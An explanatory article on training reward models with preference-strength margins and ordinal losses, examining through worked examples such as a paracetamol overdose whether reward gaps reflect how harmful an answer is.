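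The version that gave every preference equal representation was the most accurate, about 8 points above the next-best method. The other version drew pairs of preferences at random, so stronger preferences had the leading role more often. It was less accurate, but its gaps correlated most strongly with preference strength, and the assistant trained with it wrote better answers. The most accurate training method may therefore not produce the best-sized gaps. The preference strengths in this test came from language models' scores for general quality, so even the strongest correlation doesn't show that the gaps track harm.

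## Can the margins be learned from the ratings?

Ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories, can learn from the ratings how large a reward gap each grade of preference needs, so developers don't have to choose margins by hand. In tests, it predicted labellers' grades much better than the margin, scaled and soft-label losses did, and on average it ranked answers slightly better. Other methods have also raised accuracy by setting a margin for each pair without using strength ratings.

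### Giving each grade a meaning

The soft-label loss needs a target probability for each grade. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, define a grade as the labeller's estimate of the share of people who would prefer the answer. They suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer it, and then using 0.75 as the target.

They assume only that labellers are right on average, even if individual labellers are wrong. They compare this to a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

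Suppose 80% of people prefer G (the correct dose of paracetamol) to M (the rambling answer). If labellers can only pick a winner, they pick G 80% of the time. If they can also declare a tie, which counts as 0.5, they could satisfy the assumption by choosing G 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Both kinds of label have the same average, so with unlimited data both give a gap of about 1.4. But the tie option cuts the variance of a single label from 0.16 to 0.06, which makes a small dataset more informative. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer grades never make it easier for a reward model to fit noise.

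They tested the idea with labels simulated by a large reward model. A one-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% on RewardBench after training on two grades, 80.2% on three, 81.0% on five and 81.9% on the exact probabilities. Most of the improvement came from adding ties. The simulation satisfied the assumption by construction, so the test doesn't show whether real labellers satisfy it.

A grade defined this way still measures agreement, with no separate information about harm.

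### Learning where one grade ends

Afsharrad and colleagues model how a labeller chooses a grade, instead of assigning a target to each grade. The labeller perceives the gap between two answers with some random error and reports the grade whose range contains the perceived gap. Cut points separate the ranges and are learned together with the scores during training. The margin loss has no complete model of this choice.

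Their data have seven grades, from "much worse" through a tie to "much better", so there are six cut points. In the symmetric version, the negative cut points mirror the positive ones, which leaves three numbers to learn. The probability of a grade whose range runs from a to b is

P(grade) = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)

and the loss is minus the log of the probability of the grade that the labeller chose.

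Suppose the cut points are at ±1, ±3 and ±5, and a half-trained model scores M 2 points below G. "Slightly better" covers gaps from 1 to 3, so its probability is σ(1) − σ(−1) = 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. If the labeller chooses that grade, the loss is −log 0.462 = 0.77. The table gives the same calculation for every grade. The last column shows how strongly each label would widen the gap (plus) or narrow it (minus). This is σ(a − Δ) + σ(b − Δ) − 1, where a and b are the grade's lower and upper cut points and Δ is the model's current gap.

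| Grade for G over M | Range of gaps | Probability | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | above 5 | 4.7% | 3.05 | +0.95 |
| Better | 3 to 5 | 22.2% | 1.51 | +0.68 |
| Slightly better | 1 to 3 | 46.2% | 0.77 | 0 |
| About the same | −1 to 1 | 22.2% | 1.51 | −0.68 |
| Slightly worse | −3 to −1 | 4.1% | 3.20 | −0.95 |
| Worse | −5 to −3 | 0.6% | 5.15 | −0.99 |
| Much worse | below −5 | 0.1% | 7.00 | −1.00 |

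A "slightly better" label pulls the gap towards 2, the middle of its range, so it penalises a gap that is too wide, as the soft-label loss does. The range for "much better" has no upper limit. The probability of that label is 1 − σ(5 − Δ) = σ(Δ − 5), so its loss is exactly a margin loss with a margin of 5.

If the cut points stay fixed and every labeller marks G "slightly better" than M and "much better" than C (the overdose), then 152 steps of the simple training model used earlier put M 2 points below G and C about 10 points below. C is about five times as far from G as M is, compared with 2.7 times under the soft-label loss. But, as with soft labels, a page of gibberish with the same grade as C ends up equally far below G. The loss is also shift-invariant, so it does not determine the zero point.

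### Why the cut points need a penalty

Scores and cut points can grow together without limit. In the example, "slightly better" had a probability of 0.462 with a gap of 2 and cut points at 1 and 3. Doubling all three numbers raises the probability to 0.762 and lowers the loss from 0.77 to 0.27. Multiplying the original numbers by ten lowers the loss to 0.0001. This rescaling adds no information about the answers.

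Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite set of scores and cut points minimizes the loss when every gap in the training data lies within the range of its label. Multiplying all the scores and cut points by any number above 1 then lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the multiplier grows. But the loss on a gap in the wrong range grows with the multiplier, so contradictory labels can keep the scores and cut points from growing without limit.

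In practice, when the team trained a model without any constraint, its cut points and scores kept growing throughout training. They therefore added λ times the sum of the squared cut points to the loss. With λ at 0.1 or 1, the scores on new pairs settled at roughly 0 to 2 for preferred answers and −1 to −2 for rejected ones.

The penalty sets the unit of the scores, so a gap of 3 no longer simply means three times the labellers' noise. The gap for a pair that everyone grades "much better" can still keep growing, as it can under a margin loss.

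### Accuracy on six combinations

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, starting from three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench in per cent:

| Data | Base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft-label | Ordinal, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
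| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

The symmetric version did best in three of the six settings, the scaled loss in both settings with Mistral, and the soft-label loss in one with Zephyr. On average across all six, the symmetric version led the scaled loss by just under 2 points.

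On RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and on whether style misleads the reward model, the symmetric version scored highest in four settings. The margin loss scored highest with Mistral on HelpSteer3, by 62.0% to 60.1%. With Llama on HelpSteer2, it beat the symmetric version by 65.7% to 65.1%, but another ordinal loss, which sums penalties over all cut points, narrowly beat both.

The results on safety are weaker. The symmetric version had the highest accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs in only two of the six settings. Its accuracy was 70.8% with Mistral on HelpSteer2, compared with 82.4% for the scaled loss, and 76.1% with Zephyr, compared with 85.7% for the margin loss.

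In a separate experiment, the team randomly moved HelpSteer2 ratings up or down by one grade and retrained the Llama model. Its RewardBench average was 82.8% with a quarter of the ratings moved, 82.9% with half, 80.8% with three quarters and 84.6% with all of them. These figures show no trend, so part of the 4-point spread is probably chance. Most of the winning leads in the table are smaller than this spread, so they may also be partly due to chance.

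The experiment is still reassuring about careless ratings, because errors of one grade in either direction average out over thousands of pairs. But if labellers often overlook the extra zero in an overdose, they will underrate the preference for G each time they miss it, and errors in one direction don't average out.

### Predicting the grade

A better test of what the ratings add is whether the model can predict the grade of a new pair. The older losses have no cut points, so Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model with each loss, froze it, and then fitted cut points to its gaps on the training pairs. They compared these models with the symmetric version, which had learned its cut points during training:

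| Loss | Exact grade, training pairs | Exact grade, new pairs | Within one grade, training pairs | Within one grade, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled | 27.2% | 10.9% | 69.3% | 37.1% |
| Margin | 29.2% | 16.1% | 77.8% | 48.7% |
| Soft-label | 14.7% | 12.9% | 51.6% | 47.8% |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 60.2% | 29.7% | 95.7% | 72.5% |

On the 448 new pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade nearly twice as often as the margin model. It did even better on HelpSteer3, where it predicted the exact grade for about 55% of new pairs and was within one grade for 85%.

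The older losses did surprisingly badly. A program that always answered "about the same" would be within one grade on every tie and slight preference, and slight preferences alone make up about 43% of HelpSteer2's pairs with a clear winner. The margin model's 48.7% is barely better.

The likely reason is overfitting. Several passes over the same pairs stretch their gaps, and cut points that suit the stretched gaps don't suit new pairs. This would explain why the margin model fell from 77.8% to 48.7%. Fitting its cut points on pairs it hadn't trained on would have been fairer and would probably have narrowed the difference. The symmetric version clearly learned more about the grades of its training pairs, where this problem doesn't arise.

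### Smaller mistakes or a smaller scale?

Afsharrad and colleagues also found that a plain Bradley–Terry model put 433 RewardBench pairs in the wrong order, compared with 282 for the symmetric version. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse answer 3.827 points higher on average, compared with 0.501 points for the symmetric version. The team describes this 87% reduction as a large improvement in the severity of errors, where severity means the size of that gap, not the harm an answer would do.

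The drop in errors is real evidence, because rescaling the scores can't change their order. But the baseline is a loss that ignores the ratings, so the comparison doesn't show that learned cut points beat hand-set margins.

The fall in the average gap is much weaker evidence. The penalty keeps the symmetric version's scores small, but nothing similar limits the plain model's. Dividing all of the plain model's scores by 7.6 would also reduce its average wrong-way gap to about 0.50, without correcting any errors.

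The largest errors suggest that a smaller scale explains most of the difference. They reach about 20 points for the plain model and 2.5 for the symmetric version, about five times the average error in both cases. If the symmetric version specifically reduced confident mistakes, its largest errors should have shrunk more than its average error. Dividing each model's wrong-way gaps by its typical right-way gap would show whether scale explains the difference, but the published analysis uses only raw gaps.

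The smaller scale can still affect training if the KL penalty is fixed, because smaller reward gaps weaken the pressure on the assistant to exploit the reward model's mistakes and to avoid bad answers.

### A margin from the model's own predictions

Strength ratings cost money to collect, so several teams derive margins from other sources. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use the fact that a reward model usually starts out as a language model, which can estimate how likely any text is. Their act-adaptive margin is

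m = log P(preferred answer) − log P(rejected answer)

where both probabilities come from the network that they are training as a reward model. They interpret a large margin as a sign that the network is confident the label is right. A small extra term in the loss trains the network to keep predicting text well.

The method was built for chatbots that play fictional characters. One reward model judges whether an answer fits the character's background, and another judges how engaging it is. Their average agreement with human labels rose from 55.8% with the plain loss to 68.8% with the full method. The margin alone accounted for about 7.5 of the 13 percentage points, the text-prediction term for just over 4, and extra training data selected by the reward model for the rest.

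Fang and colleagues also tried the margin on general data and compared it with margins that GPT-4o had written for each pair:

| Margin | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 66.8% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 88.2% | 66.2% |
| From the network's own probabilities | 90.5% | 68.1% |

The margins based on an explicit judgement of each pair helped less than the others. This fits the results of Qin and colleagues, whose margins came from the average gap in each batch.

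A text's probability is a poor guide to severity. Suppose the overdose answer, C, matches G except for one extra zero, and the network assigns that zero a thousandth of the probability it assigns to what G has in its place. If the rest of the text is equally likely in both, the margin for G over C is log 1,000, or about 7. M is harmless but much longer. The formula adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words), so if M has 240 more tokens than G and each extra token lowers the log-probability by 1, the margin for G over M is 240. Averaging over tokens would reduce the effect of length, but the wrong zero would then add very little to the margin.

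### A margin for pairs that are hard to tell apart

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, give larger margins to pairs that the reward model finds hard to separate. They start from a cost for matching a preferred answer with a rejected one:

cost = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 − σ(Δ))

The similarity compares the network's representations of the two texts, and Δ is the current gap. The method then matches all the preferred answers in a batch with all the rejected ones using optimal transport, which finds the matching with the lowest total cost. The costs of an answer's matches determine its margin.

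The cost is 0.68 for a pair with a similarity of 0.99 and a gap of 0.5, and 0.27 for a pair with a similarity of 0.5 and a gap of 3. The overdose that copies G would form a pair like the first, so this method would help to separate it from G. It would also offset the weak updates that Xie and colleagues found for pairs with similar representations. But a copy of G with a spelling mistake would get much the same margin, and an obviously dangerous answer would get a small one because the model could already tell it apart. The margin therefore increases with how hard the answers are to tell apart, which is often lower when the error is more severe. The margin also can't exceed 1, because the cost can't.

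A two-billion-parameter model trained with this method on 40,000 pairs scored 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the plain loss and 66.1% for a fixed margin of 1. Its safety accuracy rose from 59.9% to 80.8%. The advantage disappeared with an eight-billion-parameter model and the Skywork data, where the method scored 92.1% and Skywork's own model of that size scored 92.5%. Training Skywork's model further with the new margin raised its score to 94.4%.

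Li and colleagues also tested reward models by having them pick the best of many answers. They scored the chosen answers with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. As the number of candidates increased to 405, the scores kept rising under their method but levelled off or fell under several others.

### Asking which preference is stronger

In the method of Chittepu and colleagues, a labeller compares two preferences and must judge which is stronger, but doesn't need a rating scale. The reward gap of the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. Training treats that gap as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

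This approach suits severity better than a fixed set of grades because a labeller can always judge one preference stronger than another, even where a scale that stops at "much better" can't separate an overdose from gibberish. The two preferences can also concern different prompts, so a labeller could compare the danger of an overdose with that of a threatening letter. Chittepu and colleagues base the idea on MACBETH, a 1994 decision-analysis method that builds a numerical scale from people's judgements about differences.

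Their experiments, however, measured general quality. In the main experiment, the gaps from the version that drew pairs of preferences at random had a correlation of 0.36 with the differences in UltraFeedback scores, compared with 0.34 for margins set directly from the scores and 0.29 for plain DPO. All three correlations are modest. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the random-pair version reached 81.9%, compared with 75.7% for margins set from the scores and 71.5% for plain DPO.

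The safety gain disappeared in a more realistic test, in which the team took 5,000 preferences and had GPT-4.1 judge which of two was stronger. Safety accuracy was 62.5%, slightly below plain DPO's 64.1%. The trained assistant's answers did improve, though. A reward model preferred them to plain DPO's answers 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for an assistant trained with margins from the scores.

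The most accurate version gave every preference equal representation and beat the other methods by 8 points. But when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the judgements of which preference was stronger with random labels, its accuracy rose slightly. They conclude that the gain may have come mainly from the choice of pairs, which over-represented weak preferences. The version that drew pairs at random did use the judgements, since random labels lowered its accuracy, the correlations and the quality of the answers.

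Labellers could be asked which of two bad answers would do more harm, but Chittepu and colleagues didn't test that question. Their cap of 10 on the margin would also limit the result. With that cap, a reward model's gap for a unanimous pair would reach only about 20 after 22,000 steps, whereas the assistant that sometimes misremembers a dose needed a gap of about 100.

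## Does a preference-strength rating measure severity?

A preference-strength rating measures severity only loosely. Labellers use grades such as "much better" for the overall difference between two answers, so a dangerous error can get the same grade as poor formatting. The scale also stops at its top grade, however bad the worse answer is. In a simulated navigation task, margins helped a learner rate one mistake as far worse than another, but an expert had to supply the ratio.

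### What earns a "much better"

Wang and colleagues told the labellers of HelpSteer2-Preference to judge answers on four criteria, in order of priority: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Harm isn't on the list. The grades work roughly like this:

| Grade | When labellers should choose it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | Both answers are equally correct and follow instructions equally well, with only minor differences in clarity or format |
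| Better | One answer is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
| Much better | One answer is correct and the other isn't, or one follows all the instructions and the other doesn't, or they differ greatly in readability and formatting |

Under these rules, G, the correct paracetamol dose, is "much better" than C, the tenfold overdose, because C is incorrect. A correct birth year is "much better" than a wrong one for the same reason. M, the rambling answer, is correct but harder to read, so labellers should mark G "better" than M, or "much better" if they think the difference in readability is major. If they mark it "much better", the G–M and G–C pairs get the same grade, and the margin, scaled and soft-label losses treat them alike.

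The guidelines illustrate "much better" with a prompt that asks for four ways to increase oxygen, listed with lower-case letters starting from "d". The losing answer used capital letters and made false claims about respiration. Labellers could reasonably call that a large difference in quality, even though the losing answer wouldn't harm anyone.

Taken literally, the rules would rate a threatening letter written at a user's request as "much better" than a polite refusal, even though the letter is more harmful, because it follows all the instructions and the refusal follows none. This is not a flaw in the work of Wang and colleagues, who wrote the rules for a general-purpose dataset and not a safety one, but it is a reason not to reuse such ratings as a measure of harm.

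Labellers also had to explain their choices in writing. When Wang and colleagues had a language model classify these explanations, 77.5% mentioned helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% clarity or coherence and 23.6% length. The team also looked for 24 other factors, including politeness, humour and reading age, but harm wasn't among them.

The lowest grade on Meta's scale for Llama 2, "negligibly better / unsure", combines the size of a difference with the labeller's confidence. Labellers pick it when they are certain that two answers are equally good, but also when they can't tell whether the dose in one of them is safe. Both pairs get a margin of 0, although the second may contain a lethal error.

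### Nothing lies above the top grade

Suppose four answers give the child two, five, ten and a hundred times the right dose. G is "much better" than each of them, so all four pairs get the same label. Asking more raters doesn't help when they all choose the top grade, because the average is still the top grade.

Statisticians would call the top grade of a preference-strength rating censored, because it gives only a lower limit on the strength of the preference. Similarly, a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg gives the same reading for everyone heavier. The ordinal loss of Afsharrad and colleagues correctly treats the top grade as a range with no upper end, but the label doesn't show where in that range a pair lies. Adding a grade called "vastly better" would raise the limit but not remove it.

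Comparing the bad answers with each other would show which error is worse, since most people would prefer double the dose to a hundred times the dose. But neither answer is correct, so under the HelpSteer2-Preference rules labellers are supposed to mark the pair "neither response is valid", and Wang and colleagues excluded those labels.

The payments that Whitfill and Slocum's labellers stated have no top grade, and neither do the comparisons between preferences that Chittepu and colleagues used.

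### How well labellers agree on the grade

The agreement figures given earlier for Wang and colleagues' labellers, 0.49 before filtering and 0.84 after, are weighted Cohen's kappas. This statistic is 0 for chance-level agreement, and it penalises a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more than one between neighbouring grades.

The filter kept each pair's three most similar ratings and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three spanned more than 2 points on the scale from −3 to 3. The team then dropped the 22% of pairs whose rounded average was 0, which raised kappa to 0.878.

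Much of this agreement comes from keeping only the most similar ratings. The scale has no zero, so if five people rate a pair, at least three favour the same answer, and ratings on the same side of the scale are never more than 2 points apart. Even five random ratings would therefore always include three within 2 points of each other and pass the test. The 0.878 figure describes how well the remaining ratings match each other, while 0.489 is a better guide to how well a new labeller would match an old one.

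Filtering removes careless ratings, but it can also remove the rating of the only labeller who noticed a danger. Suppose the overdose answer copies G except for an extra zero in the dose. One labeller checks the dose and marks G "much better" (−3), while the rest miss the error and mark the overdose "slightly better" (+1). With three labellers, the ratings span 4 points, so the filter drops the pair. With four or five, the three most similar ratings are all +1, so the overdose enters the training data as the better answer. If two of four labellers catch the error, the filter also drops the pair.

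The preference-strength ratings closely track the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. Slight preferences most often corresponded to a difference of 1 point on the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale, and 93.4% of strong preferences had a difference of 3 or 4 points.

Some of that correlation probably reflects labellers' consistency with their own ratings, because each labeller rated both answers for helpfulness just before choosing a preference. The helpfulness scale also stops at 0, so an answer that recommends an overdose and a page of gibberish can both score 0, and a correct answer can beat each by the same 4 points. The correlation could be this high even if neither rating reflected harm.

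### Penalties of 10 and 100

The experiment closest to this question comes from robotics. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) tested whether margins could help a learner recover the true sizes of two penalties.

In the main task, a simulated point moves across a plane towards a goal. It earns more reward the closer it gets, and loses 1 point for every time step until it arrives. It also loses 10 points for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. The learner was given the rewards for distance and time, but had to infer the penalties for the two regions.

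Papadimitriou and Brown sorted example runs into three groups of 60: good, bad and very bad. Ranking the groups implies that every good run beats every bad or very bad one, and that every bad run beats every very bad one, so a single ranking gives 3 × 60 × 60 = 10,800 comparisons. They applied a Bradley–Terry model to the average reward per time step, with a separate margin for each pair of groups. The algorithm changes one penalty estimate at a time. It keeps every change that makes the ranking more probable, and occasionally one that doesn't.

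With all margins at zero, the algorithm identified both regions as forbidden and came fairly close to the true penalties. An older Bayesian method did worse because it also penalized distance and time. But the learned rewards didn't match the true spacing between the groups. Under the true rewards, the gap between the very bad and bad runs was about four times the gap between the bad and good runs.

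An expert then told the learner that the second spacing was about four times the first. Papadimitriou and Brown tried several sets of margins, inferred the penalties under each set, and kept the one whose spacing came closest to that ratio:

| Groups compared | Margin |
|---|---|
| Good over bad | 0 |
| Bad over very bad | 2.9 |
| Good over very bad | 6.0 |

The new estimates, averaged over five runs, were much closer to the true penalties. So a Bradley–Terry model can represent the difference between a bad outcome and a terrible one, and margins are a workable way to add that information to the model.

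The expert, however, supplied the size of the difference. The ranking established that red was worse than orange, but not by how much. In this simulation, the expert's ratio matched the true rewards, which Papadimitriou and Brown had set themselves. The margins don't measure severity either. The first is 0 even though bad runs are worse than good ones, and the other two are the settings that reproduced the expert's ratio.

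The learner was also told that the penalty for a time step was exactly 1 point, so it could express each of the other penalties in that unit. Chatbot developers don't know any part of the reward model beforehand, and its rewards are measured relative to the noise in the labellers' choices. The learner was also given the two regions as yes-or-no features, whereas a reward model has to infer from the text that a dose is wrong.

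In a second task, with a simulated robot arm, the penalties were 20 and 100, but the expert described the two spacings as about equal. The ratio of the spacings can differ from the ratio of the penalties because the spacings compare whole runs, which can also differ in how long the arm takes and how much of that time it spends in a forbidden region. Similarly, a labeller who says one chatbot answer is four times as bad as another is judging the whole answer, not only the dangerous sentence.

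HelpSteer2-Preference includes nothing equivalent to the expert's statement. To use this method on the paracetamol answers, a developer would have to ask labellers how many times larger the step from M to C is than the step from G to M.

### Datasets that grade harm itself

The more direct approach is to have people grade each answer for harm. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a successor to the Safe RLHF data, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels for 19 categories of harm and, where the answer is unsafe, one of three severity levels:

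| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a limited social effect, with no law broken | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Mass casualties, or huge economic or environmental losses | National or international resources |

These levels depend on an answer's consequences, not on how it compares with an alternative. Each level also applies to a single answer, so a developer can compare levels across prompts.

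However, the levels are very broad. Under the guidelines, an answer that leads to one child's death is "moderate", and so is one that gets a business sued for using unauthorised software. Ji and colleagues told labellers that two answers at the same level can differ in safety. In one of their examples, two answers that explain how to break into a government database are both "severe", but labellers judged one less harmful.

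GPT-4 suggested the labels and people revised them. Agreement between groups of checkers, including GPT-4, ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%, though people who have seen a suggestion aren't fully independent of it. A classifier trained on the levels was right 85% of the time overall. It found 64% of the severe cases and 47% of the minor ones.

Ji and colleagues didn't use the levels to train the assistant. As in the original Safe RLHF, they trained their cost model only on comparisons and safe or unsafe labels. Yet when people separately graded answers for safety, the model's average cost rose as the grades got worse, and a cost of zero fell near those people's boundary between safe and unsafe.

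That is the best evidence here that a model can learn something about severity without severity labels. But people probably agree more readily about the most dangerous answers, and the analysis didn't separate the effect of severity from the effect of agreement.

Some scales that look like severity scales measure something else. The reward rubric in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) grades from 1 to 5 how fully an answer carries out a harmful request. The top grade covers "the requested slur, scam, malware, etc." An answer that supplies a requested slur therefore gets a 5, while half-finished instructions for attacking a hospital could get a 3.

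### Training on graded harm

OpenAI put a graded safety score into the reward for GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the reward on safety-related prompts is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with the safety policy has a safety score of 1, borderline or low-severity violations fall in between, and "severe or definitive violations" score 0.

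This scale also mixes severity with certainty, since a violation can score 0 because it is severe or because it is clearly a violation. The floor at 0 matters most when the assistant is unsure of its facts. Suppose the formula is applied to the parent's question, and a correct dose scores 1, advice to read the bottle scores 0.8 and an overdose scores 0. An assistant that answers from memory then gets a higher average score than one that recommends reading the bottle, as long as its chance of giving an overdose is below 20%. Because 0 is the lowest possible score, the formula cannot penalize the overdose any further.

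The new training made failures milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a language model graded 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Those models also differ in many other ways. In a comparison on requests about illicit behaviour where only the safety training differed, human reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe with the new training.

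Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graded score, because the new reward also encouraged safe alternatives to a flat refusal. The four-level harm scale used for the biological prompts combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is, so it doesn't measure severity alone.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) applies a margin loss to something closer to severity. Its reward model takes a written safety policy as input along with the answer. For each category of harm, a language model lists specific kinds of violation and sorts them from worst to mildest. It then writes a series of policies, the first banning only the worst kind, the second banning the worst two, and so on. During training, the reward model scores the same answer under a strict and a lenient policy, and the loss pushes the two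 scores apart by a margin.

This extra data raised accuracy at identifying which policy made an answer safer, from 58.3% to 76.2% on one test set. It also raised accuracy on ordinary comparisons between a safer and a less safe answer, from 66.1% to 76.6%.

Jiang and colleagues describe the first test as a test of severity ordering, but it is better described as a test of strictness. They kept a pair of policies only if the stricter one reliably flagged what the other flagged, and a policy that bans two kinds of content will usually do so regardless of which kind is worse. If the language model had ranked the violations in reverse order of severity, most of the pairs would still have passed. The manual check, which found 85% agreement on 100 pairs, also concerned strictness. Training with the same margin for every pair can also teach a model the order of two policies, but not how far apart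 they are.

### A test that holds agreement fixed

A direct test would measure whether a reward model's gaps rise with independently graded harm among pairs on which labellers agree equally. The test must hold agreement fixed because gaps rise with agreement. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 judged each of 512 pairs 12 times. It gave the same verdict every time on more than half of the pairs with the largest gaps, but on fewer than 40% of those with the smallest. If harmful answers also produce more agreement, harm and gap will be correlated even in a reward model that has learned nothing about severity.

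The test could use one good answer and several bad ones per prompt, so that a shift in the prompt's scores cancels out in each comparison. Specialists would grade the harm of each bad answer on a scale with no upper limit, without seeing any preferences. For medical answers, the grade might be the expected number of days of illness, with a large number for a death. Other labellers would compare each bad answer with the good one, and the reward model would score pairs it hadn't trained on.

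Measuring agreement would be the expensive part. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 35 labels per pair if the true figure is 90% and 97 if it is 50%. Even that precision is too coarse when agreement is high, because 90% and 99% agreement correspond to reward gaps of 2.2 and 4.6. Selecting pairs on which five labellers all agree wouldn't hold agreement fixed, since they would be unanimous on 59% of pairs with 90% agreement and 95% of pairs with 99% agreement. With 200 labels on a pair with 95% agreement, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.3, which is probably precise enough.

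The researcher would then fit

gap = a + b · (log-odds of agreement) + c · log(harm)

A plain Bradley–Terry model that fitted its labellers perfectly would have b = 1 and c = 0, because its gaps would depend only on agreement. If c is clearly above zero, then of two flaws that labellers reject equally often, the more harmful one tends to get the wider gap. For example, a misspelling and an overdose might each lose to G in 95% of comparisons, but the overdose would score much further below G than the misspelling does.

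To find out whether preference strengths are responsible, the researcher could train three models on the same pairs: one with the plain loss, one with a margin loss, and one with the margin loss but with the strength ratings shuffled among the pairs. Each model's gaps should be divided by its typical gap so that a wider scale isn't mistaken for a better one. If shuffling leaves c unchanged, the ratings contributed nothing to it. The regression should also include the answers' lengths and the distance between their representations, since Xie and colleagues found that pairs with more distant representations get larger updates.

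An easier version of the test requires no training. A researcher can take G and change only the dose, to two, five, ten and a hundred times the correct amount. The four wrong answers have almost the same length and wording, and labellers who have been told to check the dose should reject all of them almost unanimously. If an existing reward model gives all four about the same score, its scores don't reflect how dangerous each one is. If the scores fall steadily as the dose rises, the researcher would still have to repeat the test with other harms, because a model may give larger overdoses lower scores without scoring a threat that names a workplace below a vague one.
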